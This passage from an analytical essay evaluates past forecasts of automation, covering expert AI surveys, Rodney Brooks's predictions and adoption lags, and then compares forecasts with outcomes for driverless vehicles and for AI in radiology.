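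These are observational results, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. Developers who adopted Docker, an ordinary programming tool, also made 23% more commits in the long run. The release figure is the least certain. For interactive agents, it was 29% among users of Claude Code and close to zero among users of two rival products. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. But for every generation of tools for which the study could measure releases, the gain in releases was smaller than the gain in code written, and this pattern is stronger evidence than any single figure.

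A forecast has to cover every part of the work, through to the finished product. Someone who predicted only when coding could be automated would have been right about the ability but far too optimistic about the output.

### How long the adoption lag should be

The hotel example assumed that adoption takes five years. Brooks thinks that such estimates are usually much too short, because people confuse four time scales:

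- **Research.** A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- **Hype.** An obscure idea can fill the business press within a year, then disappear.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread after a well-engineered product exists, and hardware takes longer.
- **Reshaping the economy.** Technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping needed more than fifty years of large-scale use.

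In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks's software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux, a free version, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks also describes a contribution he made forty years before writing the piece, which took thirty years to start becoming practical.

A reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different mistake" everyone had made before. His warning is fair, but he supports it poorly, because he offers well-chosen cases without counting the technologies that spread quickly. His starting points also vary. For example, the years from Unix to Microsoft's acceptance of Linux include the invention of a new product, which a forecaster would normally count under feasibility.

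Adoption has been much faster among programmers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. They published less than four years after the first widely adopted AI coding assistant went on sale. According to Demirer and colleagues, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of public GitHub commits about a year after its release, and the true share is probably higher because developers often submit its work under their own names.

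This is strong evidence that software can come into wide use in less than twenty years, but it comes from one unusually favourable occupation. Programmers like new tools, already own the computers they need, and can test the result within minutes. Individual developers can also start using an assistant without asking their employer to reorganise anything. Evidence from firms shows less adoption. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey, conducted before generative AI spread, in which fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies, although those firms employed 18% of workers.

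Brooks's view is better supported on what happens after people adopt a tool. Developers took up AI within a few years, but releases rose much less than coding, and use of new apps did not rise at all. The fast and slow estimates partly measure different endpoints, so a forecast with a single adoption lag has to specify which endpoint it uses. For desk work done with software, it is reasonable to assume a lag of a few years until many workers use a tool. Employers will probably take longer to reorganise the work around it, but the coding data are too recent to show how much longer.

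The adoption lag is longer for robots than for software because somebody has to manufacture, deliver and repair each robot. A lag of twenty years instead of five would move the hotel forecast from 2039 to 2054. That fifteen-year difference is much larger than the six years between the example's dates for sensing and manipulation, so most of the uncertainty remains if a forecaster studies robot hands closely but guesses the lag.

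The measured adoption lag also depends on where counting starts. A commenter on Brooks's post proposed treating a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and rollout to other sites as separate stages. Counting from the demonstration makes the lag look long because it includes years of work on reliability. Partial automation can shorten the apparent lag by letting employers prepare early. Companies already sell robots that fold laundry with remote human help, so their customers are adapting their buildings and contracts before the robots can work alone. Adding a fixed lag to the date when the last required ability arrives assumes that employers do nothing until then.

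## Dated predictions scored against outcomes

If experts consistently predict robotic manipulation too early, a forecaster who dates each ability separately can add some years to the manipulation date without changing the others. This isn't possible with a whole-job forecast, which has no separate date for manipulation. The correction works only if experts keep predicting manipulation too early. Several experts have published dates for separate abilities, and enough of those dates have passed to check whether their errors are consistent.

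### Herbert Simon's split forecast

In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast the automation of thinking separately from that of sensing and movement. Langlois (2002) quotes the main predictions in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon wrote that he would be surprised if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving and information handling within a decade. He thought replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" was much further off. He gave no separate date for this, but he expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years, so he must have expected it before 1985.

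Simon's better-known prediction was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, traces it to 1960 as well, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The two predictions are compatible because this one is about technical feasibility, and Simon added that people would keep their greatest economic advantage in handling rough surroundings flexibly, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face service.

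Simon correctly expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving before they matched human hands, three decades before Moravec explained why hands are hard, but his dates were far too early. On the generous assumption that machines matched the brain's problem-solving in 2026, his date of 1970 was 56 years too early. His date of 1985 for hands is so far at least 41 years too early. Unless capable hands take until after 2041, his larger error will have been about problem-solving, which he thought was nearly solved. He did somewhat better with a narrower prediction. In 1957 he gave computers ten years to win the world chess championship, and it took forty before one beat the champion.

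Langlois still thinks the 1960 essay holds up remarkably well, because its main argument was about comparative advantage. Simon imagined computers a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Employers would then need relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the machine was better at both jobs. Such a forecast depends on how fast machines improve at one task relative to another, so it could still be right if progress on every task were equally delayed, while a predicted date would be wrong.

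### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They reported the 352 responses in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Each respondent considered only some of the milestones. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

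Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year a laboratory might need to reach a milestone, he compared what the researchers had expected within 5.5 years with what laboratories had publicly achieved within 6.5. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones, and judged that 10 had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29).

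The researchers judged the overall pace well but were less good at telling which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were met, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, but he tried only one shuffle. He also rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which he thought penalised the researchers somewhat.

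Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The table below groups his verdicts by the parts of a split forecast and lists game playing separately from other kinds of judgment. The expected numbers are sums of his rounded probabilities, so they add up to 6.8 instead of 9.

| Part | Milestones | Expected by February 2023 | Judged met |
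|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Manipulation and movement | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Judgment: playing games | 7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Judgment: language, code, music and mathematics | 17 | 2.5 | 6 |

Robots reached none of their three milestones, but three are too few to show that robotics is progressing more slowly than the researchers predicted. If their probabilities had been exactly right and the milestones independent, there would still have been a 40% chance of this result. In language and code, AI reached more milestones than predicted, which is better evidence of a forecasting error, although several of those successes are not independent because they all came from language models. The researchers also made errors in both directions on judgment, expecting the milestones in games too soon and answers to factual questions too late.

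### The milestones due in 2026

The researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities put 15 of the milestones at an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, or by mid-2026. If they were well calibrated, seven or eight of these should now be feasible. The last column of the table shows the dates researchers gave in a repeat survey in 2022, as listed in Scott Alexander's magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly*.

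| Part | Milestone | Levermore, February 2023 | Verdict in December 2026 | Even chance, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | Met | Met | 2027 |
| Sensing | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | Met | Met | 2027 |
| Sensing | Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | Not met | Undecided | 2028 |
| Movement | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | Not met | Undecided | 2032 |
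| Manipulation | Assemble any LEGO set | Not met | Probably not met | 2027 |
| Judgment | Write simple algorithms in Python | Met | Met | 2025 |
| Judgment | Answer open-ended factual questions | Met | Met | 2027 |
| Judgment | Answer questions with no definite answer | Met | Met | 2032 |
| Judgment | Explain its moves in a game | Met | Met | 2031 |
| Judgment | Read aloud like a voice actor | Not met | Depends on a listening test | 2027 |
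| Judgment | Imitate a particular singer's new song | Not met | Depends on a listening test | 2027 |
| Judgment | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | Not met | Depends on "good enough" | 2029 |
| Judgment | Learn a random computer game in ten minutes | Not met | Probably not met | 2032 |
| Judgment | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Not met | Undecided | 2027 |
| Judgment | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | Not met | Undecided | 2027 |

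Six of the 15 predictions came true more than three years early, and a calibrated forecaster should expect 8 to come true in total. The final count could be anywhere from 6 to 13, depending largely on how a grader reads the wording.

The LEGO milestone requires a robot to build any set from its pieces and instructions, using hardware not designed for the task. Some sets have thousands of small pieces, and inaccurate grasping and placing was still the most common cause of failure in the household tests that Larchenko and colleagues analysed in 2026. A robot probably can't do it yet, but the survey required only that a well-funded laboratory could manage it with a year's work, which is harder to rule out.

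The race requires a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners, who cover five kilometres in about 13 minutes. The time is a clear standard, but the survey's wording does not settle whether the robot may change batteries, follow a guide or use its own lane. The race also tests legs and balance rather than hands, so even an undisputed win would be weak evidence that a robot could make a bed.

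Levermore's one-year allowance means the count cannot be final until mid-2027. The due dates also depend on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, while others gave probabilities for fixed years, which tended to produce later dates. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers and put a 50% chance of success at 8.4 years for LEGO and 11.8 years for the race, or late 2024 and spring 2028. By those dates, the LEGO robot is already overdue, and a robot that won the race in 2026 would be early.

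The data are also thin. In 2016, only 13 people gave a year by which they saw an even chance of the LEGO milestone being met, and their answers ranged from zero to 60 years away (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

Graders can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached, even when it looks settled. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, but Alexander counted this milestone as achieved in 2023. Alexander's first table lists transcription and new views of a filmed scene as achieved, but a later table in the same article omits both. For laundry, the survey's standard was the quality and speed of a typical clothing-shop employee, but Alexander's table gives it as "the best humans", which is much higher.

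The researchers made their largest error in forecasting when AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2066, but AI systems were already proving theorems of that quality in 2026. The survey also required the AI to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict grader might not count the milestone as met, but the forecast was far too late on any reasonable reading.

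### How the later surveys moved the dates

The table gives the median change in forecast date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys for each part, calculated from Alexander's list of all 32 milestones. Because the surveys were six years apart, a date that moved six years later means the milestone was forecast to be as far away as before, and a change of zero means the researchers kept to their original forecast.

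| Part | Median change in date, 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Sensing | 2 years later |
| Manipulation and movement | 5.5 years later |
| Playing games | 6 years later |
| Language, code, music and mathematics | 1 year later |

The researchers seem to have learned from experience, because they postponed their dates for robots and games most, where AI had lagged. Within manipulation and movement, however, they moved the LEGO date by only one year and the race date by six.

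The 2022 forecasts were nevertheless much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than respondents had predicted. They had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of coming so early. AI had reached some of the nine before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. Judges also credited ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, with five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The expected order of the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

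Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a certain difficulty and give the same number whenever someone asks. If so, the good score in 2016 was partly luck. It would also be harder to use one survey's errors to correct another, because the error would depend on when researchers asked the question as well as on which ability it concerned.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Respondents gave robots an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years, and gave AI an even chance of proving publishable theorems within 22 years and of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27. AI had done both kinds of mathematics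 by the end of 2026. A forecaster who relied on these dates would have wrongly expected mathematical reasoning to take longer to automate than the physical work of wiring a house.

In their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The date with a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with tasks 45 years away and occupations 122. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the dates should be close.

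The gap may exist because the second group first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, then had to think of one that would be among the last. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work or adoption when they hear "occupation", although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Nobody combined separate dates for sensing, manipulation and judgment, so this did not test splitting the forecast into those parts. But the choice of unit changed the forecast by about 70 years, more than most corrections for past errors would.

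### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks has kept a public score of his own predictions since January 2018. He dates each one as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or not in his lifetime, which he treats as ending in 2050. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he gave early rulings on seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028. He counted six as correct, all of them "no earlier than" predictions. The seventh, the only "by" prediction, was that suborbital tourist flights would be regular by 2026, and he conceded that it was too optimistic.

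Two of the six predictions concern robots. Brooks had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He wrote that there was still no solid demonstration of even one such task. He also predicted that no robot would carry parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door before 2028. He pointed out that today's food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over.

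Both rulings look reasonable, but a prediction that sets only an earliest date is easier to get right. Someone who says that a robot will not deliver parcels indoors before 2028 is right if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that he did not expect robots too soon, but it can't show whether he expected them too late. His prediction for dexterous hands will be more informative because it sets both an earliest date, 2030, and a latest date, 2040.

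Brooks himself sometimes treats his earliest date as the expected one. He wrote that his dates for a robot that can get around almost any US home, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one, were "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated the ability. A delay can't refute a "no earlier than" prediction, so he evidently meant that the dates now seemed too optimistic. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes, which came after his review, is some evidence against that view. But putting away clutter and folding towels tests different abilities from climbing steps and squeezing between furniture.

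He also loosened a criterion. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis, by which he meant cars that needed no human help, would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services in which remote staff can intervene, provided nobody sits in the front seats. This makes the prediction easier to refute, so it is fair that he has already ruled it correct. But he did not apply the looser standard to his prediction that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose freely where to be picked up and dropped off, even in part of a major US city. Waymo's service would probably already have refuted that prediction under the looser standard.

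Brooks made fewer predictions about judgment. He expected that a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and deployed in 2025. Chatbots spread at about that time, though they may not avoid repetitive patterns.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey round from 20 April to 11 May 2026 in which one forecast was out of date almost immediately.

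A survey asked how long METR's time horizon for software tasks would be by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast more than seven months before the end of 2026. If the record doubled every four months, it would pass the other two medians within about three weeks.

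The panel also forecast when AI would complete an eight-hour task at the same success rate. The median expert expected this by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026. The trend could slow, and the tests cover only software work, but the year-end forecasts were almost certainly too low.

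On a longer-range question in the same wave, experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The researchers in the 2023 survey had given 2047 for every task, physical ones included. Leaving out physical work should not make the date later. Different people answered, and the panel's question depends on a majority agreeing, so the two dates do not directly contradict each other. Still, they are a reason to doubt that experts work out such dates by asking which ability will come last.

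The panel has also answered a survey wave on robotics. Because it forecasts software, robots and economic effects, the Forecasting Research Institute could eventually compare the same experts' errors across all three. Few forecasts from 2026 are old enough to score yet.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of the known errors in forecasting manipulation were dates set too early. Simon expected capable robot hands before 1985, and Moravec expected robots to be cleaning bathrooms by about 2010. The 2016 respondents gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about the end of 2021, and this has already taken almost twice as long as they forecast. These errors give forecasters some reason to move an expert's date for robot hands later. But the cases are few, and they may not apply to movement in general. If a robot wins the five-kilometre race before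 spring 2028, the combined 2016 forecast for running will have been too late.

Forecasts about judgment went from too early to too late. Simon expected machines to match human problem-solving half a century too early, while the 2022 respondents expected several language milestones years too late. Adding years to every forecast about machine thinking to correct for the error of Simon's generation would have made the 2016 forecasts for coding and factual questions worse. For sensing, the 2016 respondents predicted dates that were too late for transcribing speech and for showing a filmed scene from a new angle, but five milestones in one survey don't establish a lasting tendency.

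In Levermore's scoring, making every predicted date 1.5 times as distant worsened the Brier score. Changing only the dates for manipulation, movement and games would have improved it from about 0.21 to 0.19, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from games and the rest from laundry folding. A forecaster should expect a smaller gain, because anyone choosing those groups now already knows the results. The 2022 survey offers a fairer test. Its respondents predicted 2027 for the laundry and LEGO tasks, and the same correction would move both to about 2030.

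## Two job histories: driving and radiology

Checking a survey's forecasts against what happened shows which dates were wrong, but rarely why. Driving and radiology have been favourite examples in the debate about automation for at least ten years, and enough has been recorded to compare what forecasters said about each part of the work with what happened.

### Driving from 2004 to 2020

In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be very hard for computers. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* reproduces their passage about a driver turning left against traffic, who "confronts a wall of images and sounds" from cars, lights, billboards and perhaps a traffic policeman. The driver has to estimate where each object is and whether it is dangerous. Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine anyone discovering the rules for doing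 this.

They had named sensing as the bottleneck, along with the judgment needed to guess what other road users will do. Manipulation hardly matters in driving, since a computer can steer and brake electronically. They gave no date and limited their claim to what was difficult at the time, in situations that were not highly structured.

Six years later, Google had eight cars driving themselves on public roads. According to Carnegie Mellon (2010), they had covered more than 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 with only slight human help. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) lists their equipment: a laser scanner, a video camera, four radars and a position sensor. A laser scanner measures distances directly, so the software did not have to work them out from images as a driver does. The only accident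 happened when another driver rear-ended a Google car at a traffic light.

Sensing was no longer an obvious barrier, but people still had to step in when something unusual happened. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, said deployment was more than eight years away.

Others expected automation sooner. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne quoted the left-turn passage to show how quickly such views had dated, and took Google's cars as a sign that machines "may soon" do manual tasks in transport and logistics. The sociologist Karen Levy (2021) cites a 2016 White House forecast that automation threatened 80% to 100% of heavy-truck driving jobs, or 1.3 to 1.7 million.

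Ford announced in August 2016 that it would put a car without a steering wheel into commercial ride services in 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company developing its self-driving system. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee on board. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, but only around Phoenix.

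### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By October it covered 15 metropolitan areas with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). By Bloomberg's estimates, more than 2,600 of the cars were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and only dozens were in some of the newer cities (listed by city in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

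Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To meet that target, Waymo would have had to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

California requires detailed reports from robotaxi companies, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed those for the third quarter of 2026:

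- **Rides.** Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier.
- **Remote help.** Staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles or so.
- **Safety.** Waymo reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. California counts any contact, however minor, so nobody should set this figure beside human accident rates that come from police reports.
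- **Empty driving.** Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

Remote help got Waymo past the problem of rare situations. When a car can't handle a situation, it only has to detect that it is stuck, stop safely, and wait for a person. Each service also stays within a fixed area, about 860 square kilometres in San Francisco, so the company can study the roads beforehand. Levy and Murnane's doubts did not extend to highly structured situations, and Waymo made its situations more structured. The driving is still only partly automated, although the human share is small.

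The bottleneck in automating taxis has therefore moved to adoption. Waymo needs cars, permission and passengers, and the rise in empty miles may mean its fleet has grown faster than demand. Hubbard considers two other explanations: that Waymo was preparing cars for new territory, and that it spread them inefficiently after a pause in freeway driving.

### Why trucks came later

Many self-driving truck start-ups failed in the early 2020s, even though long-haul trucking looks easier to automate than city driving because a truck spends most of its time following a known highway (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Aurora, one of the surviving companies, had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026, a distance Waymo's cars cover in California in little more than a day.

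Aurora has an order for 500 trucks from a freight carrier. Its manufacturing partner aims to be building 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora's competitor Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul service as of September. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company had completed 93% of its safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to run, and still expected to start by the end of the year. Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reported that California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

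One plausible reason for the delay is that a truck can't stop as safely as a taxi when its software can't handle a situation. A taxi can usually wait on a city street until someone helps, but a loaded truck standing in a freeway lane is a serious hazard. A truck also needs a much longer distance to stop, so it has to recognise trouble further ahead. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 while its city service continued.

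There are far too few driverless trucks to have reduced the number of drivers. A full year's production of 1,000 trucks would replace 3,000 drivers if each truck did the driving of three people. That is about 0.2% of the 1.7 million drivers in the White House forecast. Paxton reports that freight companies are finding it harder to hire drivers. Robotaxis may already have taken fares from some drivers in San Francisco, but this wouldn't show up in national employment figures, which include all the cities where Waymo does not operate.

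### Whether splitting would have helped with driving

The table sets the main forecasts beside the bottleneck at the time. The last column has the benefit of hindsight.

| Date | Forecast | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane: the rules for a left turn are hard to imagine | Sensing |
| 2010 | Thrun: deployment is more than eight years away | Judgment in rare situations |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: machines may soon do transport tasks | Judgment in rare situations |
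| 2016–2019 | Ford: 2021. Tesla: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Judgment in rare situations, and proof of safety |
| 2026, taxis | Waymo: 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 | Adoption |
| 2026, trucks | Kodiak: long-haul service by the end of 2026 | Proof of safety at highway speed |

In 2004, splitting driving into parts would probably have made the forecast worse. Levy and Murnane examined the parts and correctly identified the hardest one, but they assumed engineers would have to write down what drivers know. Anyone who read them as ruling out driverless cars for several decades would have been too pessimistic, since the Phoenix service opened 16 years later.

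Thrun's 2010 forecast is the best case for predicting capability and adoption separately. The cars had just driven 140,000 miles, but he still treated deployment as a separate question. His earliest date for it, late 2018, was consistent with the opening in 2020, but like Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, his forecast gave no latest date.

The benefit is harder to judge for a forecast made in 2016. A forecaster who accepted Ford's date of 2021 for sensing and judgment, and added the five-year adoption lag from the hotel example, would have predicted widespread use in 2026. That is much more accurate than Ford's own date, but only because of the lag. She would probably also have predicted that trucks would be automated before taxis, because highways seem to demand less sensing and judgment than city streets. And she would have needed unusual foresight to include remote assistance, which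 removed much of the need for judgment in the car.

### Hinton's advice

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalled that nobody on stage objected and that he himself had found the argument compelling.

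Gans distinguishes Hinton's forecast that machines would read the images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about training radiologists, which depended on many other things. Hinton later made a similar distinction. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

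On that reading, Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole job from a forecast about sensing. That conclusion mattered to people who would finish training in the early 2020s and might work until the 2050s. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### From test images to hospitals

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

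A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. Scanners differ, and developers tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

Results in hospitals can fall far short of results in trials, as they did with an earlier generation of software. In the 1990s, experiments suggested that computers could help radiologists find breast cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid radiologists an extra $7 per screening for using one. By 2010, radiologists used such software on about 74% of American mammograms.

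The software was a disappointment. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted it. Those seven carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean the film was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018.

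Newer systems have done better. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI helped decide whether one reader was enough. In results published in 2023, radiologists in the AI group found about one more cancer per thousand women while doing 44% fewer readings. American clinics could not cut readings as much this way, because they normally use only one reader.

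Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, cites several studies in which AI identified up to half of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal. When people read only the remaining scans, accuracy was at least as good as when people read them all without AI. Sensing is probably no longer the main obstacle to automation, at least for these common scans.

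### Payment, liability and approval

The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. It has cleared only a few systems to work alone, including IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The patient must be an adult who hasn't already been diagnosed with the disease, and the software has to reject poor images and refer the patient to a specialist. Like a Waymo car, it can work alone because it hands over the cases it can't handle. Developers must seek new approval whenever they retrain a model, so products in hospitals lag behind those in laboratories.

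Insurers are cautious too, because a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. According to Mousa, malpractice policies now often cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed. IDx-DR's maker addressed this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow its instructions. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that let software read scans alone would save some of a radiologist's time but lose the fee.

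Companies have still made many products. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) counts 25 AI radiology products on the US market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the latest year. Use is much more limited. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI.

### How much of the job is reading images

Commentators often say that radiologists have kept their jobs because they spend only about a third of their time reading images. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes the study behind this figure. An observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours in 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 43.8% supervising scans, carrying out procedures, teaching, and in meetings and consultations. They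 spent most of the rest deciding how to perform the scans that doctors had requested.

Langlotz averaged that study with another and arrived at 66.7%, but his category also includes performing procedures. He thinks both studies overrepresent academic hospitals, and he also tested a figure of 80%. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and do little there except read scans.

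The choice of figure makes a large difference. If AI did all the work in a category that takes up a share *s* of radiologists' day, they could handle 1/(1 − *s*) times as many patients.

| Share of the day that AI takes over | Patients per radiologist | Radiologists needed for the same number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 36.4% | 1.6 times as many | 36% fewer |
| 66.7% | 3 times as many | 67% fewer |
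| 80% | 5 times as many | 80% fewer |

Even the lowest share, 36%, would mean losing more than a third of the posts if the number of scans stayed the same, so it can't explain why posts increased. Hospitals have not handed over most of the reading, and they have ordered many more scans.

The change from film to digital images was a precedent for the second part. Mousa reports that the switch raised radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, without layoffs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order more scans when results come back quickly.

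Demand for radiologists has stayed strong. The number active in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Training programmes, which Hinton wanted to stop, offered a record 1,208 places that year.

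### Two split forecasts for radiology

Gans and his co-authors published a rough split forecast in *Prediction Machines* two years after Hinton spoke. They accepted that machines would become good at reading images but listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term. The table arranges their list and Hinton's forecast by part.

| Part | Forecast | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Hinton: better than radiologists in five to ten years | Better on many single findings in tests, but not on the full range of scans |
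| Manipulation | Gans and co-authors: people will still use live images during procedures | Correct |
| Judgment | Gans and co-authors: people will choose images, interpret the machine's output and sometimes overrule it | Largely correct |
| Adoption | Gans and co-authors: people will train machines on new technologies | Correct, but payment and liability rules matter more |

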